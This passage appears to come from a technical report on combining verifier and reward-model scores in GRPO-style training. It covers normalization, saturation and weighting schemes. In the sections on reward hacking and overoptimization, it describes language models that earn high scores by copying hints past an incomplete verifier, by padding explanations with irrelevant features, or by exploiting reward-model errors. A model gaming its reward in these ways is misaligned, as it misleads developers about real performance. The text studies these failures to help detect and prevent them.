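Here $n$ is the number of prompts, $u$ is the fraction of groups whose responses all have the same score, and the subscripts $v$ and $r$ stand for verifier and reward model. The factor $\ell$ is the mean response length if every token in the batch has equal weight, and 1 if every response has equal weight.

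The number of prompts is the easiest of these factors to control, but if a developer simply merges datasets, their sizes determine it. Lv and colleagues sampled uniformly from their whole dataset, which has 7,908 exact-match questions and 120 summarization prompts. The exact-match questions therefore had about 66 times the weight of the summarization prompts, however well the divisor equalized the scales.

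Reasoning responses are usually long, so their weight in the update depends on how the loss handles length. In the supervised fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-R1, mathematics samples average 6,094 tokens and general ones 1,420, a ratio of 4.3. The original GRPO loss weights every response equally, but under Dr. GRPO a response with 4.3 times as many tokens contributes 4.3 times as many terms. Lv and colleagues average over the tokens in each group, so longer responses count for more within a group but every prompt has the same total weight.

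Uniform groups are harder to notice because their share changes during training. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain only passes. At a 99% solve rate, 92% do. These verifier groups drop out of the update, while $u_r$ stays close to zero because reward-model scores almost never tie. The update therefore shifts toward the open-ended prompts as the policy masters its mathematics problems, even if no settings change.

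The next table uses the length ratio of 4.3 to give the verifier's share for a batch with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt. The 42% row corresponds to Lv and colleagues' data before training, when a 4-billion-parameter model solved about 31% of the prompts on every attempt and 11% on none.

| Uniform groups among verifier prompts | Equal weight per response | Equal weight per token |
|---|---|---|
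| 0% | 50% | 81% |
| 42% | 37% | 71% |
| 80% | 17% | 46% |
| 95% | 5% | 18% |

Discarding uniform groups does not correct this by itself. DAPO discards them and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Nearly all the open-ended prompts pass this filter, but only 58% of the mathematics prompts do, so if the replacements come from a common pool, the batch is again 37% mathematics. The developer has to refill each kind of prompt separately to keep the intended mix.

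Normalizing per scorer also corrects for uniform groups, whose scores have a standard deviation of zero. Lv and colleagues' $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ averages over all prompts, including those with uniform groups, so it shrinks as such groups become more common, and the advantages in the other groups grow. This is why the first mathematics problem in the example has a typical advantage of 1.41. But if 95% of the groups were uniform, the remaining 5% would have advantages about 4.5 times their usual size, and a few problems would determine what the policy learned from mathematics.

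Tasks with equal numbers of groups and tokens can still move the parameters by different amounts. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained three models with GRPO on batches that sampled every task equally often. The squared gradient norm was up to 15 times as large for coding as for the MATH problems. In a separate mixture of mathematics tasks, it was up to 33 times as large for basic arithmetic as for harder problems, which is like giving arithmetic a learning rate 5.7 times as high.

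Wu and colleagues found that larger advantages went with larger gradients within a task but not across tasks, and that response length did not explain the differences. Arithmetic had the largest gradients even though the trained models solved about 96% to 99% of its test problems and uniform groups should therefore have been common.

Larger gradients did not mean faster learning. With Qwen2.5-7B, coding had the largest gradients but among the smallest gains in reward. When the researchers sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. All the tasks had verifiable answers, so it is unknown how much gradient size differs between prompts scored by a verifier and prompts scored by a reward model. A developer could measure the difference by computing the gradient for each kind of prompt separately.

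### DeepSeek-R1's mixed stage

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large training run that used both scorers. DeepSeek first trained the model on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards, then fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples. A second stage of reinforcement learning combined reasoning prompts with general ones.

| Data | Prompts | Main reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | answer matches the reference |
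| Code | 17,000 | program passes the tests |
| Science | 22,000 | correct option chosen |
| Logic | 15,000 | automatic check of the answer |
| General | 66,000 | reward model for helpfulness or safety |

Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness or the safety dataset, and only the corresponding reward model scored the responses to it. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judged each pair four times with the order randomized, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses. This reward model scored only the final summary, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning. The safety model was trained on responses labeled safe or unsafe, and scored both the reasoning and the summary.

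Two smaller terms applied to both kinds of prompt. One rewarded correct formatting, and the other was the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. Before normalization, the total reward was a plain sum:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{language}} & \text{for reasoning prompts},\\ R_{\text{reward model}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{language}} & \text{for general prompts}. \end{cases}$$

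GRPO then divided by each group's standard deviation, so a large spread in the reward model's scores could not by itself make general prompts outweigh reasoning prompts. A large spread could still leave the formatting and language terms with almost no effect within a general prompt, since the language term ranges only from 0 to 1.

Like the formatting reward in *Thyme*, the language term can determine the whole update when every answer is wrong. For example, if four answers are all wrong and correctly formatted, but two are entirely in the target language and two are 98% in it, the first two get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. In a separate test on a smaller model, the language reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding performance. The test did not examine whether uniform groups caused the drop.

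The second stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. The researchers state that longer training with the preference reward may lead to reward hacking, which is also why they had excluded reward models from reasoning prompts. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming-competition site, declined. Even when the scorers are used on separate prompts, then, a policy can lose coding ability as its reward-model score rises.

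The short schedule limited exposure. The first stage used 32 questions per step, with 16 responses each, and the second stage kept most of those settings. If it also kept the batch size, 400 steps covered 12,800 questions. Even if all of these were general questions, they made up less than a fifth of the general prompts. The first stage's penalty on distance from the reference model had a weight of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced that model every 400 steps. Because this restraint was so weak, stopping early was probably the main protection.

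*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose current version covers DeepSeek-R1, explains the order of training differently, arguing that preference rewards became feasible only after the earlier stages had established the model's reasoning. DeepSeek's plot supports limiting the length of preference training but doesn't show whether starting it earlier would have done more harm.

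## How training collapses onto the easiest reward

DeepSeek kept its preference training short because a policy can raise its reward-model score without writing better responses. More generally, a run that trains on two scores often ends with one near its maximum and the other neglected. This outcome has three separate causes, though developers tend to call it reward hacking whatever the cause. Normalizing each score within the group removes only one of the three.

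| Cause | Example | Does normalizing help? |
|---|---|---|
| One score varies more within groups | reward-model scores with a standard deviation of 2.24, verdicts with one of 0.5 | yes |
| One score is easier to raise | stopping before 4,000 tokens is easier than solving the problem | no |
| One score is wrong about some responses | C, a polished wrong answer, has the highest reward-model score | no |

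Normalization changes the scores of responses the policy has already written. If the reward model dominates because its effective weight is 4.5 times the verifier's, dividing each set of scores by its own standard deviation makes the two weights equal.

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't make a difficult task easier. Suppose a policy solves 5% of its problems and keeps half of its responses within a length limit. In groups of 16, the length score differs between responses in almost every group, but the verdicts differ in only 56% of groups. In the rest, every answer is wrong, so there is no verdict signal to rescale. Even where both scores vary, the policy may learn to stop earlier in one update but need many to learn a better solution.

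Normalization also does not correct a mistaken score. It is an increasing linear function, so it preserves the order of the responses. C's reward-model score of 8 becomes +1.34, still the highest in the group, so the policy still learns to write responses like C.

Several causes can operate in the same run. Ichihara and colleagues' Llama model stopped writing Japanese because the readability score varied more than the translation score and was high for English text. By contrast, Li, Woo and colleagues' models learned to give negative answers even though both of their scores were 0 or 1, so an unbounded scale was not the cause.

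### Length is easier to learn than correctness

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for responses within 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the model reached a nearly full length score within about 100 of the 500 training steps. Correctness fell during the same period and then recovered, more fully under GDPO. Since GDPO normalizes the two rewards separately, a difference in their variance can't be the main reason the model learned the length reward first.

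A more likely reason is that stopping sooner earns the length reward on every problem, so the length updates from different prompts reinforce each other. The steps that lead to a correct answer differ from one problem to the next, so the correctness updates reinforce each other less.

The methods also differed later in training in a way the average length score did not show. After about 400 steps, the longest response in each GRPO batch began to grow sharply, even though the average score stayed almost perfect. Under GDPO, the longest response kept getting shorter. The size of the advantages may explain this. If eight of 16 responses are correct and one of those eight is the only response over the limit, GRPO gives that overlong response an advantage of −0.88. GDPO gives it −2.87 before the batch step, because a rare violation is far from the group mean in standard deviations.

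A developer who cares more about correctness than length would lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and setting the weight on length to 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. The next table shows how the share of overlong answers on AIME changed relative to a length weight of 1.0.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |
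| 0.5 | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 0.25 | clear increase | clear increase |

The test used 30 problems with 16 responses each, so 0.2 points is a single response out of 480, and halving the weight had almost no effect. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit for both methods on AIME, and on the easier MATH problems it relaxed the limit only for GDPO.

Liu and colleagues conclude that weights don't reliably set priorities when one goal is much easier than the other. Weights cancel in all-wrong groups under GRPO but not under GDPO, yet both methods barely responded to changes in the weights, so the cancellation can't fully explain the result.

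Treating the weight as a price helps to explain it. Ignoring normalization, a short response earns a length reward of $w$, while a long one earns more only by being correct more often. A policy that maximizes the expected total therefore writes at length only if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{long}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{short}) > w.$$

At a weight of 0.5, extra length must raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points. Few problems are likely to meet that condition, so reducing the weight from 1.0 to 0.5 changes little. At 0.25, many more problems might qualify. The weight's effect depends on how it compares with what the policy gives up to earn the reward, which may be very little.

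The same reasoning explains why adjusting the weight worked better when Liu and colleagues gated the length reward, giving it only for correct answers. The share of overlong responses then rose steadily as they lowered the weight from 1.0 to 0.25. Suppose the policy solves a problem 20% of the time with a short response and 33% with a long one. With an ungated length reward, the short response has the higher expected reward at all four weights, because the long response's accuracy gain of 0.13 is smaller than even the lowest weight, 0.25. With the gated reward, the expected reward is $0.2(1+w)$ for a short response and 0.33 for a long one, so the long response becomes the better choice as the weight falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

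### When one score stops varying

Once nearly every response is short enough, nearly every response gets the same length reward, so length contributes almost nothing to the advantage. Correctness then determines most of the update, which probably helps it recover. An easy reward with a maximum therefore has little effect once most responses reach that maximum, though the policy may get worse in other ways before then.

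When the verifier is the score that saturates, the reward model takes its place. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives the arithmetic for standardized scores. If a score varies in $M$ of $B$ groups, then its mean squared value over the batch is

$$\frac{1}{BG}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{G} z_{ij}^2 = \frac{M}{B},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the standardized score of response $j$ in group $i$. Reward-model scores almost never tie, so their value stays close to 1. The verifier's value falls as more groups pass or fail completely.

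This table gives the verifier's share of the total squared advantage in groups of eight, assuming every prompt has the same pass rate and the two scores are uncorrelated. The weights give both scores equal influence when half the group passes.

| Pass rate | Groups with both verdicts | Verifier's share, sum-then-normalize | Verifier's share, per-source normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 46% | 50% |
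| 80% | 83% | 33% | 45% |
| 90% | 57% | 20% | 36% |
| 95% | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| 99% | 8% | 2% | 7% |

Per-source normalization slows the decline but doesn't stop it, because a group whose responses all pass or all fail has no differences in verifier score to rescale. GDPO's batch step doesn't help, because it divides both scores' contributions by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. If the verifier were the only scorer, that step would multiply the advantages in the remaining mixed groups by $\sqrt{B/M}$.

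What happens next depends on whether most responses pass or fail. Suppose 95% of responses pass and the reward model starts to favor responses that are more often wrong. As the pass rate drops towards 50%, more groups contain both verdicts, so the verifier's influence grows and opposes a further drop. But if only 5% pass, a further drop makes mixed groups even rarer, so the verifier's influence shrinks as the policy gets worse. Li, Woo and colleagues' failed runs ended with a correctness reward of 0.02 to 0.03, which fits this account.

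A reward model's score has no maximum, so unlike the length reward, it doesn't stop contributing to the advantage. This makes it especially important that the score is accurate for the responses it ranks highest.

### Exploiting a reward model

If a collapse occurs when training on only one score, competition between scores can't have caused it. Tao and colleagues trained on only the score from AceMath-7B-RM, their mathematics reward model, on four sets of problems. They tracked its mean score alongside accuracy on MATH500.

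| Training problems | Mean reward-model score | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath, hard to verify | below 5 at first, over 30 within 100 steps, above 40 by step 150 | about 75% at step 50, below 20% at step 100, nearly zero at step 150 |
| OpenMath, mixed | kept rising, past 35 | about 80% at step 100, nearly zero at step 150 |
| OpenMath, easy to verify | rose more slowly | about 80% by step 120, then stable |
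| DAPO, easy to verify | rose moderately | 75–78% throughout |

GRPO standardized the score within each group in the usual way, so normalization did not prevent the collapse.

Tao and colleagues connect the difference to the reward model's training data, which consisted of problems with checkable answers, so its scores should be less reliable on other problems. Difficulty may also have contributed, because the hard-to-verify set probably includes many problems that are hard to solve. If the policy can seldom solve a problem, exploiting an error in the reward model may be the easiest way to raise the score. On easier problems, it can earn a high score by answering correctly.

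These were single runs, and two stable curves over a limited number of steps don't prove that training on verifiable problems is safe. The mixed run's accuracy was among the highest of the four at step 100, but the run had failed by step 150. The final benchmark results don't show the collapse. The policy trained on hard-to-verify problems with the reward model alone scores 79.6% on MATH500, so the results probably come from a checkpoint before the collapse.

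Researchers call this pattern overoptimization. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton began measuring it systematically in 2022. They used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and optimized against a weaker proxy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reports that enough optimization against the proxy eventually lowered the gold score. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. The gap between the two scores grew predictably with the strength of optimization, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores, while policy size mattered little across the two sizes tested.

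In a newer study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label comparisons and trained proxy reward models from language models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula relates the outcome to the amount of preference data and how far the policy may move from its starting point, and it explains 97% to 99% of the variation. They tested it with best-of-n sampling and policy tilting, which shifts probability towards high-scoring responses, so the fit doesn't establish when a GRPO run will collapse.

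A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set predicts this danger poorly. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that give their judgments as generated text. Models that reasoned before judging did better on static tests than models that gave only an answer, but they usually did worse when used to train policies. Some intermediate checkpoints also worked better as scorers than the fully trained reward models. A static test contains existing responses, while training moves the policy toward new ones that score higher.

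Larger reward models led to better policies in that study, even when the reward model was larger than the policy. Tao and colleagues saw little benefit from a larger reward model in HERO, but HERO's verifier limited the reward model's influence in mixed groups.

### Exploiting a verifier

A policy can get a verifier's maximum score with wrong answers if the check is incomplete. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a small example in which they knew whether each response was correct. The model had to replace each of six digits with two others according to a rule, producing a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt also included a hint with the right last two digits but an error earlier, so copying the hint passed the check.

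The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds, sampling eight responses to each of two prompts per round. The table gives averages over five runs on test prompts, for two versions of the fine-tuning mixture.

| Correct, copied and rejected examples | Accepted, before → after | Correct, before → after |
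|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 69.5% → 99.4% | 30.5% → 2.2% |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 80.5% → 98.8% | 31.2% → 0.5% |

The verifier gave correct and copied answers exactly the same reward, so nothing in the reward itself favored copying. To explain the shift, Moya and colleagues analyze training as continuous gradient ascent on the verifier's reward. Let $p$ be the chance that the verifier accepts a response and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses. The log-odds of a wrongly accepted response against a correct one then change at the rate

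$$p(1-p)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big].$$

The first term is positive if the change that makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones also favors wrong responses that pass. The second term is never negative, and for given gradients it grows with $q$. As wrongly accepted responses become more common, they account for more of the update, which makes them more common still. But the first term can be negative and outweigh the second, so the policy doesn't always move towards the error.

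The effect of training also depends on how many accepted responses are wrong at the start. In a simulation with a much simpler policy, correctness rose throughout training when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was 50%. Verifier reward rose in all three cases.

The language-model experiment shows that this collapse can happen, but it doesn't estimate how often it does. The researchers put the hint in every prompt and taught the model to copy it before reinforcement learning began. Even so, correct solutions almost disappeared after only 320 sampled responses.

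In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) help explain when such errors spread. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer but kept the number of verifier errors constant.

| Problems sharing each wrong answer | Accepted responses that were wrong | True accuracy |
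|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| 64 | 16.0% | 84.0% |

Before reinforcement learning, about 12.8% of accepted responses were wrong, so training removed most of the isolated errors but not the one shared across all problems. The problems all use the same parameters, so accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on the others, while rejecting it makes it less likely. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own parameters, it made practically no difference whether the problems shared the wrong answer.

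The increase from 12.8% to 16.0% is within the error of the ten-run average, and the median was below the starting level. At three times the chosen learning rate, wrong answers accepted on every problem increased in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. The reliable finding is that widely shared errors survive training better than isolated ones.

Moya and colleagues' hint fits this explanation if "sharing" refers to a strategy instead of a particular answer, because copying works on every prompt. Stopping early to earn a length reward also works on every prompt. A reward model that consistently favors polished wording may likewise be easy to exploit, even if each of its scoring errors is small.

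Adding a reward model also changes the relative odds of responses that pass. If training reached the exact optimum with a penalty of weight $\beta$ on distance from the reference model, the verifier alone would leave the relative odds of any two accepted responses unchanged. Adding a reward model with weight $w_r$ would multiply those odds by $e^{w_r\Delta s/\beta}$, where $\Delta s$ is the difference between their reward-model scores. If $w_r$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1 and a wrongly accepted response scores three points higher than a correct one, its odds relative to the correct one increase by a factor of about 20. If the correct response scores three points higher, its relative odds increase by the same factor.

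### Saturation, noise and systematic errors

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of verifier error on one task. A language model had to explain why a computer security policy allowed or blocked an action. The policies had few enough possible inputs for a program to calculate which features determined each decision. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several imperfect verifiers and also scored every response with an exact verifier based on this calculation.

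The next table covers one run with each verifier. Selection error, measured before training, is the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. The true score before reinforcement learning was 0.731. A step has no signal if every response in its groups gets the same reward.

| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training | Steps without a signal | Features cited, start → end |
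|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.000 | 0.838 | 11 of 150 | 5.3 → 3.9 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 | 137 of 150 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Checks whether the cited features suffice | 0.208 | 0.667 | 68 of 150 | 6.0 → 7.5 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678 | 0 of 150 | 5.8 → 4.3 |
| Confuses some related features | 0.030 | 0.844 | 9 of 150 | 6.2 → 4.2 |

The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every response the maximum score, so it no longer provided a training signal. If the second scorer had been a reward model, its scores would have determined nearly every remaining update.

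The sufficiency check failed differently because it tested whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features never lowered the reward, so the model learned to cite more of them, in one case citing eight features when three mattered. On held-out cases, the verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667.

Random mistakes also lowered the true score, but they had no consistent pattern for the policy to exploit. A verifier that confused related features did little harm, because it still ranked most explanations correctly. Several other verifiers, including a language-model judge, scored too high or too low overall without causing measurable damage. This agrees with how GRPO works, since it cancels a shift in the level of the scores but preserves mistakes in their order.

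When the researchers repeated the sufficiency test with other models and software, the final true score was lower than the exact-verifier control's in all ten training runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The gap was 0.017 to 0.096 points, compared with 0.218 in the original setup, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

### What to log

A developer can distinguish most of these failures by logging four quantities while the policy trains.

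| Quantity | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Mean of each raw score | one score rises quickly while another falls |
| Variance of each score within groups | the variance of one score approaches zero |
| Correlation of each score with the advantage | an important score has a correlation near or below zero |
| A held-out measure of the intended result | it falls while the training scores rise |

The means must come from the raw scores, since every standardized score has a mean of zero. The variance should be an average over groups, because pooling the whole batch mixes in differences between prompts. It also helps to log the share of groups in which each score varies at all, because many groups with small differences can have the same average variance as a few groups with large ones. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines this share as the fraction of prompts that can produce non-zero advantages.

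In the running example, adding the scores directly at equal weights gives the verifier's score a correlation of −0.83 with the advantage, even though its standard deviation is 0.5, the largest possible for a pass/fail score. When a score varies substantially but has a low correlation with the advantage, this suggests a problem with the weights or disagreement between the scorers. If a score doesn't vary within a group, it has saturated, and changing its weight will have no effect there. The correlation is also undefined in these groups, so a developer should record them separately rather than silently omit them.

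A developer can also store the covariance between the scores in each group to tell whether a low correlation comes from large reward-model variance or from disagreement with the verifier.

None of these training statistics can establish that accepted answers are correct. Moya and colleagues prove that a log containing only prompts, responses, verdicts and quantities derived from them would look the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. A reward model might provide a clue if its scores began to diverge from the verifier's, but itisn't reliable because it makes errors too, so someone has to check a sample of the accepted answers by other means.

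In the experiment, each accepted response had a 25% chance of an exact check, and training used the results to lower the probability of wrongly accepted answers. An average of only 72 checks per run raised correctness to 95.2%, compared with 2.2% for GRPO alone. The checks made no mistakes and could be run on any accepted response, which may be hard to arrange for longer tasks.

The held-out measure should be independent of both training scores, and developers need to take it often. In Tao and colleagues' run on hard-to-verify problems, accuracy fell from about 75% to below 20% in 50 steps, so testing every 100 steps could have missed the best checkpoint.

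A single average score can also hide this problem. Arunkumar and colleagues took the model that had learned to cite too many features and tested it on real security policies. It had the highest overall score of any model they compared, 0.779, because citing nearly everything gave it a recall of 0.965. But its precision, the share of cited features that mattered, tied for the lowest at 0.702.

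## Changing weights during training, constraints and separately trained policies

If one score is near its maximum while another is falling, a developer can change the weights partway through the run. Several methods do this automatically. A constraint replaces the fixed weight with a minimum pass rate. Another approach is to train a separate policy for each reward and combine the policies afterwards.

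### Lowering the weight of a mastered reward

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* proposes SA-MRPO, short for Saturation Aware Advantage Reweighting for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization. It standardizes each score within the group, as GDPO does, then multiplies each weight by a factor that shrinks as the score's average approaches its maximum:

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1-s_k)^{\gamma}, \qquad s_k = \frac{\bar r_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}.$$

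Here $\bar r_k$ is the mean of score $k$ over the batch, and the exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly the weights respond. For a verifier, $s_k$ is the pass rate. When $\gamma$ is 0, every factor is 1 and the method is the same as GDPO. When $\gamma$ is 0.75, a length score averaging 0.95 has a factor of 0.11, and a verifier with a 50% pass rate has a factor of 0.59. Length then counts 18% as much as correctness.

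The formula needs a known minimum and maximum, which a raw reward-model score lacks. PAR supplies both by turning the score into a probability of beating a reference response. The next table applies SA-MRPO to the verdicts and PAR scores of the running example, in which A and B are correct and C and D are wrong. The nominal weights are equal, $\gamma$ is 0.75 in the last two rows, and the advantages are shown before batch normalization.

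| State of the batch | Weights (verifier, PAR) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with $\gamma = 0$ | 1 and 1 | −0.26 | +0.36 | +0.26 | −0.36 |
| Pass rate 50%, mean PAR score 0.8 | 0.59 and 0.30 | +0.22 | +0.40 | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| Pass rate 95%, mean PAR score 0.6 | 0.11 and 0.50 | −0.53 | −0.22 | +0.53 | +0.22 |

While correctness is the harder goal, the method corrects the signs for A and C. Once the policy passes 95% of the time, the method makes both correct answers less likely and both wrong ones more likely. At that pass rate, in groups of eight with uncorrelated scores, it cuts the verifier's share of the total squared advantage from 25% under GDPO to about 1.5%.

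A lower pass rate raises the verifier's weight again, so the method does pull correctness back, but not to any particular level. Its researchers acknowledge that nothing in it forces the policy to keep a mastered reward. Let $g_v$ and $g_r$ be the gradients for the verifier and the preference score. They derive that a small step along the combined gradient lowers the verifier's training objective when

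$$\tilde w_r\, g_v \cdot g_r < -\,\tilde w_v\, \lVert g_v \rVert^2.$$

Suppose the verifier and reward-model gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.3, a mild conflict. With equal weights, correctness still improves. At a 95% pass rate, the verifier's weight is 0.21 times the reward model's, so correctness falls. If the mean PAR score stays at 0.6, the pass rate stops falling at about 92%, or at about 65% with a cosine of −0.9. The drop would probably be larger in practice, because the verifier's gradient shrinks when few groups contain both passing and failing responses.

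None of the experiments tested this case, because correctness was always the harder reward. In the main comparison, the researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics with a correctness check and a length score that fell from 1 at 1,024 tokens to 0 at 2,048. The table shows averages over three runs on problems from DeepScaleR, the training dataset. DVAO and SAW are two other methods from 2026 that set weights based on how much each score varies.

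| Training | Correct | Length score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 0.419 |
| GDPO | 44.8% | 0.997 |
| DVAO | 45.2% | 0.996 |
| SAW | 51.0% | 0.927 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 47.6% | 0.986 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 48.5% | 0.966 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 53.3% | 0.923 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 1$ | 54.0% | 0.899 |

As $\gamma$ increases, correctness rises and the length score falls. This is good evidence that the exponent controls the trade-off, and that the score on a mastered reward falls when its weight is reduced. A developer might accept a length score of 0.90 instead of 1.00, but would be less willing to accept the same loss in correctness.

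On four outside benchmarks, SA-MRPO with $\gamma = 0.75$ averaged 49.9%, compared with 47.4% for SAW, 42.6% for GDPO and 47.8% for the untrained model. The SA-MRPO model used 856 tokens per response, compared with 2,212 for the untrained model. Although average accuracy rose, accuracy on the hardest benchmark, AIME 2024, fell from 50.0% before training to 28.3% after. SA-MRPO's lead over SAW is uncertain because it is only slightly larger than the variation between runs.

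With Qwen2.5 models, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, but it produced more overlong responses in 10 of the 15. On code, it raised the share of tests passed on three of four benchmarks, but it also raised the share of programs with errors on three of the four.

### Weights from variance and gradients

A score can have room to improve because the policy is doing badly or because the score is faulty. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* tested the second case by setting the length score to zero for an arbitrary 30% of responses. Compared with training on clean scores, correctness fell by 10.2 percentage points under DVAO, about as much as training had gained. It fell by 5.9 points under GDPO, 2.3 under SAW and 2.1 under SA-MRPO with $\gamma = 0.75$. These were single runs, but the large loss under DVAO makes sense because arbitrary zeros increase a score's variance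 without adding useful information.

Reward models cause another problem for variance-based weights. The SAW implementation in these tests used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The raw reward-model scores in the running example have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.24, so their coefficient is 0.45. Lowering every score by five points makes the mean zero and the coefficient undefined, so a developer would have to set the zero point first.

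Earlier work set the weights from the policy's progress. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, propose two methods. The simpler one keeps the developer's weights and compares each new checkpoint with the Pareto front, the set of earlier checkpoints that no other checkpoint matches or beats on every score. It then multiplies every reward in the next batch by

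$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta H),$$

where $\Delta H$ is the volume of score space that the new checkpoint adds to what the front already covers. The multiplier is 0.5 if the checkpoint adds nothing and approaches 2 if it adds a lot.

This multiplier doesn't change the balance between rewards, and it cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, just as HERO's per-prompt weight does. If the GRPO code included that division, the runs with and without the method differed only by chance. Their accuracy differed by +1.8, −0.7 and +0.3 points across the three weightings tested, which is about what chance would produce. REINFORCE doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so there the multiplier acts like a changing learning rate.

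The second method does change the balance. For each reward $i$, it computes a separate gradient $\nabla J_i$ and updates the weight by

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i \exp(\kappa I_i)}{\sum_k w_k \exp(\kappa I_k)}, \qquad I_i = \nabla J_i \cdot \sum_k \nabla J_k,$$

where $\kappa$ is a step size. A reward gains weight if its gradient is large or points in the same direction as the others. Suppose that two rewards start with weights of 0.5 and have perpendicular gradients of length 1 and 2. Then $I$ is 1 and 4, and with $\kappa = 0.1$ the weights become 0.43 and 0.57. This would be risky with raw reward-model scores, because a larger scale produces larger gradients, which would then earn the reward model still more weight.

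Lu and colleagues avoided that risk by using only 0/1 rewards, one each for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. During training, the weight on conciseness fell from one third to about 0.2 and most of the difference went to accuracy, which fits the view that conciseness is easier to learn. With GRPO, their method reached 83.6% accuracy with 650 tokens per response, while the three fixed weightings reached 83.0% to 83.6% with 831 to 861 tokens.

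Fixed weights did just as well elsewhere in the same paper. With a constant learning rate instead of a declining one, a weighting that favored conciseness and clarity reached 83.7% accuracy, also with 650 tokens. The main benefit of the gradient method therefore seems to be that the developer doesn't have to search for good weights, rather than that it improves on the best fixed ones. Lu and colleagues also report limited gains with Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose shorter responses were consistently less accurate.

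### A minimum pass rate

A developer who wants good writing without losing correctness can state that goal directly, by maximizing the preference score subject to a minimum pass rate. If $P$ is the policy's pass rate and $d$ is the minimum, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu \ge 0}\ \ \mathbb{E}[s] + \mu\,(P - d).$$

This expression is called the Lagrangian, and $\mu$ is its multiplier. The policy trains on the preference score plus $\mu$ times the verdict, so $\mu$ acts as the verifier's weight. After each batch, the algorithm updates it by

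$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu + \eta\,(d - P)\big).$$

Suppose the minimum is 80%, the step size $\eta$ is 2 and the multiplier starts at 1. The next table shows how the multiplier changes over three batches and the resulting advantages in the running example. Each score is standardized separately, and the raw reward-model score has a weight of 1.

| Pass rate in the batch | New multiplier | A | B | C | D |
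|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1.0 | −0.34 | +0.55 | +0.34 | −0.55 |
| 70% | 1.2 | −0.14 | +0.75 | +0.14 | −0.75 |
| 70% | 1.4 | +0.06 | +0.95 | −0.06 | −0.95 |
| 90% | 1.2 | −0.14 | +0.75 | +0.14 | −0.75 |

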